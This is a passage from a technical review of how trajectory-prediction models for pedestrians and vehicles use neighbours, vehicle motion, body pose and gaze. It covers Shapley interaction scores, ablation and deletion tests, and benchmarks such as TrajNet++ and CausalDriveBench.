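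In a hypothetical scene, a woman stands at a kerb while a car approaches, and another pedestrian is far down the street. The model forecasts her path with different inputs removed. Makansi and colleagues remove her past movement by replacing it with that of someone who stands still. They remove the car or the other pedestrian by cutting the link between that road user and her inside the model.

| Inputs switched on | Forecast error (m) |
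|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| The car | 2.6 |
| Her own past | 1.2 |
| Her own past and the car | 0.6 |

The distant walker changes none of these figures. The car lowers the error by 0.4 metres if it is added before her own past and by 0.6 metres if it is added after. The Shapley value averages these reductions over every order in which the inputs could be added. The car comes before her own past in half of the orders, so its value is $(0.4+0.6)/2=0.5$ metres. By the same method, her own past has a value of $(1.8+2.0)/2=1.9$ metres, and the distant walker has a value of zero. The values add up to 2.4 metres, which is the full reduction in error from 3.0 to 0.6 metres.

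For $n$ inputs, with $e(S)$ as the error when only the inputs in the set $S$ are on, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\Big(e(S)-e(S\cup\{i\})\Big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ arrive before $i$.

Makansi and colleagues take the largest value among the neighbours in each scene, which in the example is the car's 0.5. They then average these maxima over the thousands of scenes in a dataset and call the result the social interaction score. Taking the maximum makes sense because usually only one or two neighbours matter, and averaging over everyone in view would dilute their effect. As a control, they added a random person from another time or place, who cannot have influenced anyone in the scene.

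They applied the method to three models from 2020, Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet. On ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone recordings and the nuScenes driving data, a person's or vehicle's own past movement accounted for nearly all the improvement. The social interaction score was close to zero, and the random person contributed about as much as the real neighbours.

Their ablation, which removes all neighbours at once and measures the error again, led to the same conclusion. The figures below are for Trajectron++ and are comparable only within each row, because the datasets use different scales.

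| Dataset | minADE with neighbours | minADE without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

SportVU contains the movements of the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games, where players make nearly every run in response to someone else. On this dataset, the error rose by 36 per cent without the neighbours, and a real player contributed much more than a random one. The same design can therefore learn to use neighbours when the movements in the training data depend heavily on them.

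Makansi and colleagues also built a stronger version of Trajectron++ that has a separate link for each neighbour, whereas the original merges all neighbours of one type into a single link. On basketball, removing the neighbours raised the stronger version's error by 57 per cent. On nuScenes, the stronger version cut the error from 0.49 to 0.26 metres, but the error stayed at 0.26 when the neighbours were removed. A model can therefore improve a lot on a driving benchmark without making better use of the other road users.

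The ablation does not retrain the model, and a court with only one player is unlike anything in the training data. The rise in minADE on basketball may therefore come partly from the unfamiliar input as well as from the loss of useful information. This matters little for the traffic and crowd datasets, where removing everyone else raised minADE by at most 0.01, even though the empty scenes were also unfamiliar.

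Makansi and colleagues warn that a small score does not prove that neighbours had no influence on the person, because the model may have failed to learn it. If other evidence shows that the influence exists, a score near zero points to a fault in the model. A high score only suggests real influence, because something outside the data may have affected both road users, such as an unrecorded glance that makes a driver brake.

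### What an average hides

The tests above report averages over all cases, and interactions may be too rare to affect an average much. Suppose that 2 per cent of the cases in a test set involve a real interaction and that the model's error there is 1.5 metres, against 0.4 metres in the other 98 per cent. The average error is

$$0.02\times 1.5+0.98\times 0.4=0.422\ \text{metres}$$

A better interaction encoder then cuts the error in the interactive cases to 0.5 metres and changes nothing else:

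$$0.02\times 0.5+0.98\times 0.4=0.402\ \text{metres}$$

The model's error falls by two-thirds in the cases that matter most for safety, but its average error falls by only 2 centimetres. Another model could reach the same average by reducing the error for everyone else from 0.40 to 0.38 metres, without predicting interactions any better. A benchmark that reports only the average would show no difference between the two models.

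This also limits what one can conclude from the near-zero results. A model that made excellent use of neighbours in 2 per cent of scenes could lose only 2 centimetres of accuracy on average when the neighbours were removed, and Trajectron++ lost 1 centimetre on ETH-UCY. The social interaction score has the same weakness, because it takes the maximum within each scene and then averages across scenes. If one scene in fifty has a score of 0.5 metres and the rest have zero, the dataset's score is 0.01 metres.

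The problem affects training less than scoring, because many networks minimise the squared error, which gives large errors more weight. In the example, the interactive cases account for 7 per cent of the average error but about 22 per cent of the squared error, so training still adjusts the network somewhat to reduce the errors on them. Whether the network can learn to predict these cases depends on how many varied examples that 2 per cent contains.

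### Deleting road users from traffic scenes

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) examined individual scenes as well as averages, and used driving data rather than crowd data. It tested models including Wayformer, MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The models forecast the path of the automated vehicle that made the recording, so the results concern how a vehicle responds to pedestrians and other road users, not how pedestrians respond to vehicles.

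Roelofs and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second scene and mark every road user who influenced the automated vehicle. They counted a road user as relevant if at least one annotator marked it, and they told annotators to include doubtful cases. Even so, only 13 per cent of road users counted as relevant on average. They then deleted different groups of road users from the models' input and measured the absolute change in minADE for each scene.

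| Deleted from the scene | Average change in minADE (m) |
|---|---|
| All relevant road users | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 |
| Irrelevant road users, equal in number to the relevant ones | 0.051 |
| Everything stationary, such as parked cars | 0.089 |

If the models used other road users as a driver does, deleting the irrelevant ones would not change the prediction error. In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in some it changed by more than 1 metre, and in a few by as much as 8 metres. Averaged over all scenes, the change was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, depending on the model. Deleting relevant road users changed the error almost three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones, so the models distinguished between them to some extent.

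The large changes suggest that the models use other vehicles partly as a substitute for the map. In one scene, the vehicle turned right, but the model no longer predicted the turn after the irrelevant road users were deleted. In others, the forecasts broke the rules of the road layout after the deletion, as if the model had been inferring where the road ran from the cars on it. Such a model responds to a row of parked cars because they show where the road runs, which has nothing to do with negotiation. Training on scenes with some stationary road users randomly removed reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and made its ordinary forecasts more accurate.

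Deleting the relevant road users is harder to interpret, because the vehicle would have driven differently without them but the test still compares the forecast with the path it took. A model that correctly predicted a faster drive through an empty junction would score worse. That may help explain why deletion improved the score in about 43 per cent of scenes, whether the deleted road users were relevant or not.

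### One at a time or all at once

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the labels describe road users individually, while the test removes the irrelevant ones together. Road users who each make no difference alone may make a difference as a group. In a simulated crowd, they found that a walker often changed course after more than two individually irrelevant neighbours were removed. If the same happens in traffic, a model may be right to change its forecast when many such road users are removed at once.

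The strength of this objection depends on how people assigned the labels. If two pedestrians cross together in front of a car, removing either one would leave the car waiting, so a test that removes one road user at a time would call both irrelevant. Roelofs and colleagues used human judgment partly because earlier automatic methods had this problem, and a person watching the scene would probably mark both pedestrians. The objection is stronger for chains of influence, which Roelofs and colleagues did not expect people to trace. In their example, a vehicle is behind a queue of five cars, and only the nearest car would count as relevant. Deleting the irrelevant road users then removes the four cars that were holding up the nearest one, and in that edited scene a real vehicle would soon be able to move.

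Rahimi and colleagues replaced the human labels with a simulation. They placed 8 to 18 walkers in an open area, gave each a goal, and moved them with a collision-avoidance rule. They then removed one walker and ran the same scene again. The average distance between a person's paths in the two runs measures the removed walker's true effect on that person, which recordings of real traffic cannot provide. They also separated direct effects from indirect ones. For example, an elderly man indirectly affects a walker who never saw him if he makes someone else step aside into that walker's way.

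Rahimi and colleagues had six models predict a path with and without each neighbour, then compared the neighbour's predicted effect with its true effect. The errors were 0.02 to 0.05 metres for irrelevant neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 metres for neighbours with a direct effect, and 0.35 to 0.72 metres for those with an indirect effect. The model they examined most closely systematically underestimated the effects of neighbours, most severely the indirect effects.

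They interpret the small errors for irrelevant neighbours as a sign that the models are already fairly robust. However, a model that ignored everybody would do even better on that measure, because it would predict no effect and the true effect is almost zero. The errors for neighbours who do matter are more informative, and models with better ordinary accuracy did not consistently have smaller ones. The model with the lowest ADE, 0.237 metres, had the largest errors for both direct and indirect effects. The model that estimated the effects best had an ADE of 0.307 metres.

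The simulation was also used to train networks to rank simulated neighbours by how much they mattered, while they learned to forecast real paths. On ETH-UCY, a network trained this way on a quarter of the real data outperformed the standard version. On recordings of basketball rebounds, adding the ranking task reduced ADE from 0.562 to 0.544 metres, about 3 per cent. The simulated walkers avoid collisions by a fixed rule, so they always respond in the same way. The simulation has no cars, and no walker hesitates over who should go first. The method can therefore teach a model to account for a person in the way, but not how two people settle who goes first.

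### Benchmarks and models built for interaction

One reply to these findings is to score interactions separately. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2021) does this with a benchmark called TrajNet++. The benchmark sorts paths by whether people stand still, walk in straight lines, interact, or change course for some other reason. It also divides interactions into types such as following somebody, avoiding a collision and walking in a group. Finally, it counts how often predicted paths collide, a fault that displacement error can miss. If two people pass half a metre apart, their predicted paths can each be only 25 centimetres off and still collide.

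TrajNet++ solves the averaging problem for crowds, but a collision count doesn't measure whether a model correctly predicts who gives way. If a man and a woman approach the same gap, a forecast in which he stops and one in which she stops are both free of collisions. When a car meets a pedestrian at a crossing, a forecast must get this right. The benchmark's categories also cover only interactions between pedestrians, so a good result on it doesn't show how a model handles an approaching car.

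A second reply is that interaction encoders are useful in crowded places. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument for a transformer called InSyn in *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling*. InSyn divides the space within 2 metres of a person into four quarters and finds the nearest neighbour in each. It labels a quarter "no neighbour" if it is empty, "in sync" if the nearest neighbour is the same person as at the previous time step, and "conflict" if the nearest neighbour is somebody new. The model combines these states with the distances and a predicted goal for the walk.

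On ETH-UCY, counting only the best of twenty forecasts, InSyn's average displacement error (ADE) averaged 0.26 metres, compared with 0.36 without the quarters and the states. Including them reduced the error from 0.60 to 0.36 in the ETH scene, a passage where people walk in both directions, but only from 0.28 to 0.27 in the sparse Hotel scene. This is consistent with neighbours mattering mainly in busy places.

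Other figures that Zhai and colleagues report make the gain look smaller. A transformer from 2021 that receives no information about neighbours had an average ADE of 0.31, so it did better than the stripped-down InSyn. The table sets its results in each scene beside those of the full model and the constant-velocity rule:

| ADE (m), best of 20 | ETH | Hotel | Univ | Zara01 | Zara02 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
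| InSyn, with neighbours | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Transformer without neighbours | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Constant velocity, random changes of direction | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

InSyn's lead comes almost entirely from the ETH scene. Over the other four scenes, both transformers have an average error of about 0.23 metres. In the three scenes from the UCY recordings, where Zhai and colleagues say that interactions dominate, using neighbours is associated with 2 to 4 centimetres less error. The last row comes from Schöller and colleagues, whose selection of test paths may differ, but their 2019 rule had a lower average error than all ten earlier models in the comparison by Zhai and colleagues. Those models date from 2019 to 2025, and their errors range from 0.29 to 0.54 metres.

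That comparison leaves out stronger models. AgentFormer, a 2021 transformer that uses neighbours throughout, had already reached an error of 0.18 metres on the same recordings with the same kind of score. The constant-velocity rule is therefore no longer competitive with the best networks on ETH-UCY, and the 2019 result holds only for the networks of its time. It is unclear how much of the progress comes from using neighbours, because newer models also handle goals, time and the spread of their guesses differently. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the ablations on the new models and report the interactive cases separately.

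InSyn's categories also show how hard it is to define an interaction from positions alone. If a stranger walks straight towards a woman and remains the nearest person in the same quarter, the model labels him "in sync" after the first step, just as it labels a friend at her side. The 2-metre limit is also short. Two people walking towards each other at 1.3 metres per second each cover that distance in less than 0.8 seconds, so the interaction input contains nothing about an encounter due two or three seconds later. Zhai and colleagues chose the limit because it gave the best average ADE, which is again dominated by people who are not about to meet anyone. In one of their examples, the model overestimated the influence of an approaching pedestrian and predicted too large a swerve.

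InSyn, like the social forces and pooling grids before it, models interactions between pedestrians. Schöller and colleagues suggested that interactions between pedestrians and vehicles might be easier to predict, because vehicles move in a more structured environment. Studies that add the vehicle's motion to a pedestrian model report gains.

### A pedestrian who might step out

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the newest test in this line, includes questions about pedestrians who did nothing. It examines vision-language-action models, which take camera images, write out their reasoning and produce a path for the car. Such a model may not output forecasts for other road users, so the benchmark scores its answers and its planned path.

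For scenes from nuScenes, a language model drafted a graph of everything that affected the car, and people corrected it. The graph labels each visible road user or object "active" if the car would have moved differently without it, "dormant" if it has no effect now but could have one after a single realistic change within half a second, and "distractor" otherwise. In one illustration, a car drives through a green light past a parked car and a pedestrian beside a crosswalk. The light is active, the pedestrian is dormant and the parked car is a distractor.

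The dormant class is close to the situation of the woman at the kerb. It includes a pedestrian at the kerb who faces the road and moves forward, but not one who walks along the pavement. People found it the hardest class to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between two annotators was 0.63 on whether something was dormant and 0.87 on whether it was active. Chembu and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to honest differences of opinion about what a pedestrian intended.

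Ten driving models and three general-purpose ones were tested on 7,285 questions. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than guessing, which would give about 46 per cent. The models averaged 48.5 per cent on questions about dormant road users. The driving models more often attributed the car's behaviour to something conspicuous but irrelevant, while two of the three general-purpose models tended to err in the other direction.

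The second half of the benchmark changes the scene and checks the path the model gives. In one example, the car is turning left at about 4 metres per second, and the model has to suppose that a person steps off the far kerb onto the crosswalk ahead. It then has to say whether the car would need to brake or steer, and give the car's path for the next three seconds. The results pool such cases with changes to vehicles and traffic lights, and give no separate figure for pedestrians.

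On 209 changes of this forward-looking kind, the planned paths were on average 4.46 metres from the reference path, compared with 3.70 metres in the unchanged scenes. The error of UniDrive-VLA, the most accurate planner in the unchanged scenes, rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres. Over all 1,000 altered scenes, Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases, and RecogDrive's in 89 per cent. WiseAD adapted its path in the right direction in 48.7 per cent of cases, more than twice the share of any other model, but its error in unchanged scenes was 2.91 metres. Across the thirteen models, the ability to answer the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path.

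Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to real encounters. First, nobody can record what a driver would have done if the pedestrian had stepped out, so a language model generated the reference paths, and software checked that they avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Second, the driving model receives the change as a sentence, while the camera images still show an empty crosswalk. A model that ignores the sentence might still brake for a person who appears in the images.

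Chembu and colleagues examined this gap in a single scene, where a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the written reasoning of two of the driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, with five invented versions. In one, a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, and in another, the light had turned red and the car had to brake at once. As long as the models had the camera images, the planned paths barely changed. One scene is weak evidence, but the result fits the low scores on the altered scenes. To decide whether to slow down for a pedestrian who may step out, a planner needs to compare two futures that the camera has not yet recorded. In these models, a written description of an alternative future had little effect on the planned path.

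## What vehicle motion, body pose and gaze add to a prediction

To measure how much an input improves a forecast, researchers train the same network with and without it and compare the errors. They have done this for the approaching vehicle's motion and for the pedestrian's head orientation, body pose and gaze. Deleting a road user from the input of an already trained model shows how much that model relies on the road user, but not how much the information improves the forecast, because a model trained without it might have reached nearly the same forecast by other means.

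### The approaching car

*Understanding Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions with Vehicle Mounted Vision* (Ridel, Deo and colleagues, 2019) presents a small LSTM model that predicts the paths of pedestrians seen from a car in inner-city traffic. Three encoders separately summarize the pedestrian's positions, the car's positions and the pedestrian's head orientation over the last second, and a decoder turns these summaries into a path for the next two seconds. The test set consisted of 834 trajectories of pedestrians judged by a person watching the video to be intending to walk through the car's lane. This avoids the dilution in most benchmarks, where few of the pedestrians are dealing with a car.

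Ridel and colleagues scored the model by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight than ADE does. The error was 0.53 metres with the pedestrian's path alone, 0.443 metres with the car's path added, and 0.427 metres with head orientation as well. The car's path cut the error by 16 per cent. Head orientation reduced it by another 1.6 centimetres, which may be noise, because with so little data the network's random starting weights alone caused small changes in the output. The extra inputs also made little difference once a pedestrian had decided and started to walk.

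A larger test gave more mixed results. Zhang and Berger (2023), in *Analyzing Factors Influencing Pedestrian Behavior in Urban Traffic Scenarios using Deep Learning*, used 450 of Waymo's urban recordings to forecast 4.8 seconds of movement from 3.2 seconds of observation. They added information about other road users to an LSTM and to a convolutional network that forecasts all future steps at once. The table gives the ADE for pedestrians in front of the recording car.

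| Inputs besides the pedestrian's own path | LSTM (m) | Convolutional (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.369 |
| Other pedestrians | 0.396 | 0.351 |
| Vehicles in the scene | 0.400 | 0.373 |
| The recording car | 0.400 | 0.343 |
| Other pedestrians and the recording car | 0.403 | 0.355 |
| All of these | 0.404 | 0.369 |

Adding the recording car's motion reduced the convolutional network's error by 7 per cent and the LSTM's by 3 per cent. Adding all the vehicles helped the LSTM and slightly hurt the convolutional network. With every input at once, the convolutional network did no better than with none. Zhang and Berger suggest that joining the features end to end may be a poor way to combine them, or that the inputs overlap. The network's design matters a good deal here. The older *Social LSTM* also took the other pedestrians as input, but its error of 0.440 metres was worse than that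 of the LSTM that ignored them. A null result may therefore be due to the network's design rather than a lack of useful information in the inputs.

The reported gain also depends on the baseline. Zhang (2022), in *Predicting Pedestrian Behavior in Urban Traffic Scenarios Using Deep Learning Methods*, reports that an LSTM with other pedestrians and vehicles as inputs had a 7.46 per cent lower ADE than *Social LSTM*, 5 per cent lower than a plain LSTM, and 3 per cent lower than a version that already included other pedestrians. On these recordings, *Social LSTM* did worse than the plain LSTM (an ADE of 0.402 against 0.392 metres over all pedestrians).

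Some influences on a crossing fall outside the few seconds of data that these models use. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Machine Learning Methods* (Zhang, 2024) found in simulator experiments that crossing decisions depend partly on how long a pedestrian has waited and how many gaps in traffic they have let pass. A pedestrian who has stood at the kerb for half a minute has the same recent path as one who stopped there four seconds ago.

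### A vehicle influence function

The networks above encode the car's effect in thousands of weights that are hard to interpret. In *Off The Beaten Sidewalk*, Anderson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2020) instead wrote the effect as an explicit function with a few learned values, and their model has fewer than 40 parameters. They designed it for shared spaces, which are streets with few markings or barriers between people and vehicles, where pedestrians and drivers negotiate who goes first.

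At each step, the model calculates how close the pedestrian and the vehicle will come if both keep their velocity, and how soon. A learned function turns these two numbers into a risk score $r$, and the probability that the pedestrian yields is

$$P(\text{yield})=\frac{e^{r}}{1+e^{r}}$$

A risk score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. A pedestrian who does not yield carries on at her desired velocity $v$. One who yields moves at

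$$v_{\text{yield}}=f(x_\perp)\,v$$

where $x_\perp$ is her sideways distance from the vehicle's line of travel and $f$ is the vehicle influence function. If $f$ is 0.5 at some distance, a yielding pedestrian walks at half speed there. Anderson and colleagues learned its values at one-metre intervals out to 6 metres, beyond which the model ignores the vehicle. The learned function acts like an invisible kerb about 3 metres from the vehicle, and pedestrians slow down before they reach it. Many earlier models allowed only walking or stopping, so they could not use this slowing as an early sign of yielding.

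The tests used two sets of recordings. DUT contains a marked crosswalk and a shared space, and inD contains four intersections without signals. Each model was trained on one set and tested on the other. The table shows the average error of predictions five seconds ahead.

| Model | DUT (m) | inD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 2.31 | 3.42 |
| S-GAN | 2.20 | 3.74 |
| MATF, a deep network that pools all road users | 3.37 | 2.65 |
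| Vehicle influence model | 1.41 | 1.42 |

The small model performed much better, but the test favoured it. Deep networks often lose accuracy in places they have not seen, and S-GAN did worse than constant velocity on inD. The small model also received ten positions a second, while S-GAN received two. The comparison did not include a version of the small model without the vehicle, so its lead does not show how much the influence function alone contributes.

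A second experiment tested how much it helps to know the vehicle's future path. The model normally assumes that vehicles keep their current velocity. In scenes with a single moving vehicle, Anderson and colleagues instead gave it the path the vehicle actually took, as an automated car could do with its own plan. The average error five seconds ahead fell by 2 to 4 centimetres, from 1.29 to 1.25 metres on DUT and from 1.85 to 1.83 metres on inD. Some of that improvement may reflect the driver reacting to the pedestrian rather than the pedestrian reacting to the car.

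In this model, the vehicle can slow the pedestrian, but a pedestrian who steps out has no effect on the vehicle. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed vehicle path is wrong when the vehicle and pedestrian keep responding to each other. They argue that a fixed path suits an automated car that has committed to a plan. However, a car at a kerb should be ready to abandon its plan.

### What the car's speed reveals

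Drivers in recorded traffic often brake because somebody is about to cross, as in the 100 encounters. A car's speed can therefore improve a forecast even if the model has learned nothing about how pedestrians respond to cars.

*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) describes a test of how the car's speed affects models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross. In cases where the pedestrian meant to cross and the car was slowing, the researchers replaced the car's speed with speeds from cases where it was constant, and left the information about the pedestrian unchanged. The models' AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen crosser above a randomly chosen non-crosser, fell by 12.8 per cent. Putting a slowing car into cases where the pedestrian did not mean to cross and the car had held its speed lowered the AUC by 7.8 per cent.

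The researchers concluded that speed can bias a model by capturing the vehicle's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's. Swapping in the wrong speed does not distinguish this bias from a real effect of speed on pedestrians, who do take braking as a cue to go, because the models should do worse in either case. The two explanations lead to different predictions once an automated car chooses its own speed, because a model that has only learned drivers' habits will be too confident that a pedestrian will wait for a car that holds its speed.

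### Body pose

A pedestrian can turn her shoulders or shift her weight before her path changes. *Social-Transmotion* (2023), a transformer that accepts body pose along with past positions, anticipated sudden turns better when it was given pose. Models that receive only positions often miss these turns.

*MUSCLE-NET* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that uses body pose. OpenPose software finds 18 body joints, such as the shoulders, knees and ankles, in each camera image. Each joint has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so a skeleton is 36 numbers per frame. The model also receives the corners of a box drawn around the pedestrian (four numbers) and the car's speed (one number), over 15 frames, or half a second.

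Each of these three streams has its own encoder, which turns every frame into a list of 64 numbers and then summarises them over windows of 1, 3, 5 and 15 frames. Before combining the streams, the network multiplies parts of them by learned weights between 0 and 1 to reduce the influence of signals that look unreliable. It then passes summaries between the streams, and a final layer merges the streams. The decoder makes a rough forecast of where the box will be over the next 1.5 seconds and refines it in stages.

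Liu and colleagues removed inputs and added random noise to the pose on PIE, the in-car video dataset. The errors are mean squared errors in pixels.

| Inputs | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 28 | 61 |
| Without pose | 17 | 32 | 70 |
| Without the car's speed | 16 | 35 | 73 |
| Pose with small noise (standard deviation 2.5) | 14 | 34 | 68 |
| Pose with medium noise (5) | 16 | 38 | 71 |
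| Pose with large noise (10) | 24 | 43 | 76 |

Squaring the errors makes the gain from pose look larger than it is. At 1.5 seconds, squared errors of 70 and 61 correspond to typical errors of 8.4 and 7.8 pixels, a difference of 7 per cent. One second ahead, even the smallest noise made the forecast worse than using no pose at all, and at 1.5 seconds medium noise had the same effect. The learned weights should have reduced the influence of a bad signal, but they did not prevent this.

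Adding the car's speed improves the prediction, but in this test that is not evidence of interaction, because the model predicts a position in the image and the camera moves with the car. As the car drives forward, a person standing still drifts towards the edge of the image and appears larger. The model needs the car's speed to predict this, even if the person has not noticed the car.

In one of the failures that Liu and colleagues show, a pedestrian suddenly stops near the kerb and the model predicts the wrong path, even though its input included the pedestrian's pose over the last half-second. They attribute the failure to the model's reliance on past motion.

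In real traffic, parked cars and other people often hide part of the body. Arashima, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Robust Human Trajectory Prediction via Self-Supervised Skeleton Representation Learning*, measured the effect of missing joints on JTA, a dataset of crowds in a virtual city. Starting from *Social-Transmotion*, they compared three remedies. The first fills in the missing joints before forecasting. The second trains the predictor on skeletons with half the joints missing. The third, their own, trains a separate pose encoder to reconstruct hidden joints, then attaches it to the predictor and keeps it fixed. The table gives the ADE in metres over 4.8 seconds.

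| Share of joints missing | None | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social-Transmotion* | 0.920 | 0.940 | 0.969 | 1.050 |
| Missing joints filled in first | 0.920 | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.973 |
| Trained on incomplete skeletons | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.960 |
| Pre-trained pose encoder | 0.898 | 0.913 | 0.934 | 1.017 |

The pre-trained encoder performed best until more than 40 per cent of the joints were missing. Training on incomplete skeletons kept the error almost constant as more joints went missing, but reduced accuracy when the whole body was visible.

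To test how much each model depended on pose, Arashima and colleagues set the pose input to zero. The error of *Social-Transmotion* rose from 0.920 to 1.563 metres, and that of their own model from 0.898 to 2.389. These increases overstate the value of pose, because the networks had learned to rely on a skeleton and predicted poorly without one. The original *Social-Transmotion* paper reports an ADE of 0.99 metres from past positions alone. If the two tests are comparable, a complete skeleton reduces the error by only about 7 centimetres, and with 60 per cent of the joints missing the standard model does worse than one that never had a skeleton.

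### Gaze and automated shuttles

Recordings from cars don't measure pedestrians' gaze, though head direction gives some indication of it. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) measured gaze in virtual reality for *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*. Fifty-one people, averaging 27 years old, walked through a 10 by 5 metre room while a headset showed them a shopping street modelled on Delft in the Netherlands. The street had no crossings, signals or lane markings. Each participant walked from a start circle to a goal while one or two automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h, and the headset tracked their eyes.

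The experiment varied four things:

- The shuttle either kept its speed or began to brake when it detected the pedestrian 12 metres away.
- The angle between the shuttle's direction and the pedestrian's was 45, 90 or 135 degrees. At 45 degrees the shuttle came from the side and partly from behind, so people had to turn to see it. At 135 degrees it came towards them.
- There was a single shuttle, or two with a gap of 3 or 5 seconds between them.
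- An eHMI on the shuttle's window was on or off.

This makes 36 combinations, of which each participant saw 12. After the removal of faulty trials, 537 remained.

The model uses one LSTM encoder for the pedestrian's positions and speed, another for the distance to the shuttles, and a third for gaze or head direction. It combines the encoders' final summaries with the four experimental conditions, which Li and colleagues call the situational context. From two seconds of observation, it predicts the next two seconds. The baseline has only the first two encoders, so it still receives the distance to the shuttles. No participant appears in both the training and the test data.

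The baseline's FDE was 23.90 centimetres. Adding head direction reduced it by 2.96 per cent, gaze direction by 3.95 per cent and situational context by 5.17 per cent. Gaze and context together reduced it by 8.47 per cent, to 21.88 centimetres. These are the best results among several ways of encoding the same signals. The three encodings of gaze with context gave reductions of 6.61, 7.24 and 8.47 per cent, so the last figure is probably somewhat too high.

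| FDE (cm) | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.23 | 21.30 | 23.89 |
| With head direction | 26.39 | 20.79 | 23.08 |
| With gaze direction | 25.77 | 20.72 | 22.98 |
| With context | 25.36 | 19.93 | 23.27 |
| With gaze and context | 24.67 | 19.31 | 22.25 |

Using gaze instead of head direction reduced the prediction error by 0.62 centimetres at 45 degrees, but by only 0.07 at 90 degrees and 0.10 at 135. Li and colleagues do not consider the difference over all angles conclusive, because it fails two of three statistical tests under their stricter threshold for multiple comparisons. One explanation they offer for the pattern is that the eyes start to move 20 to 40 milliseconds before the head, but the recordings have only one measurement every 50 milliseconds, so this lead can hardly explain much. Their other explanation, which fits the data better, is that at 45 degrees some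 participants turned their heads fully towards the shuttle, while others turned mainly their eyes, so that their head direction was a poor guide to where they were looking.

Adding context very slightly increased the forecast error at half a second and one second ahead, but reduced it from 23.90 to 22.66 centimetres at two seconds. Part of this gain comes from a label for whether the shuttle is yielding. A shuttle that starts 17.3 metres away reaches the 12-metre mark after about 1.3 seconds, so it has barely begun to brake in the first two-second window. Without the label, the model has to infer yielding from a small change in distance. An automated shuttle could supply this label for itself from its own driving plan, but not for other vehicles.

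In this experiment, the researchers decided whether the shuttle would yield, whereas in recorded traffic a driver may be reacting to the pedestrian. Participants crossed in front of the first shuttle in 261 of 266 trials when it yielded and in 82 of 271 when it did not. That difference measures the effect of the shuttle's behaviour on pedestrians, which an interventional prediction needs. Li and colleagues report prediction errors by approach angle but not by whether the shuttle yielded, so it is unclear how well the model forecasts the 82 trials in which participants crossed in front of a shuttle that did not yield.

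Participants had almost no influence on the shuttle, which followed a script except when it braked for a pedestrian it had detected. Hesitating, stepping back or staring at it could not change what it did. A model trained on these trials can learn how people respond to a shuttle that yields, but not the feedback that arises when a driver also responds to them. Gaze could have lowered the error even if the model learned nothing about this feedback, because people tend to look where they are about to walk.

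The gaze data came from an eye tracker inside a headset, accurate to about one degree, and a car's cameras cannot measure gaze that precisely. They can estimate head direction, which gave a gain of 2.96 per cent in this experiment, but that gain relied on the headset's precise measurements. Eye-contact detectors for cars are designed to detect a simpler signal, whether the pedestrian is looking at the vehicle. When Li and colleagues gave their model a yes-or-no label for whether the participant was looking at a shuttle, the FDE rose slightly, from 23.90 to 24.12 centimetres.

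## Whether models reproduce known patterns of human interaction

Researchers can also study a model's forecasts as behaviour, much as psychologists study the choices of participants in an experiment. People who share road space follow regular patterns. For example, pedestrians often start to cross before a yielding car has stopped completely. A model that has learned how people interact should reproduce these patterns, regardless of its displacement error.

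### Merging onto a highway

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, ran this kind of test on recordings from two American highways, US101 and I-80. The recordings contain no pedestrians. They trained three models to forecast five seconds of a vehicle's movement from three seconds of observation:

- CSP-LSTM, a neural network descended from *Social LSTM*, applies the same kind of social pooling to vehicles.
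- IPBT uses neural networks to weigh candidate paths along the lanes of the map, then revises its forecasts where the predicted paths of different vehicles would collide.
- BIP-KM infers a driver's likely goal from physical models of motion. It forecasts each vehicle alone, with no information about the others.

Five seconds ahead, their root-mean-square errors were 4.49, 5.62 and 6.21 metres.

One test concerned a vehicle on the on-ramp and a vehicle in the nearest highway lane. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated how long each would need to reach the merging point at its current speed. The difference is the merging vehicle's lead time:

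$$T=\frac{d_h}{v_h}-\frac{d_m}{v_m}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the merging point and $v$ is the speed, for the highway vehicle ($h$) and the merging vehicle ($m$). If the highway vehicle is 90 metres away and travelling at 30 metres per second, it needs 3 seconds to reach the merging point. If the merging vehicle is 50 metres away and travelling at 25 metres per second, it needs 2 seconds, so it leads by one second.

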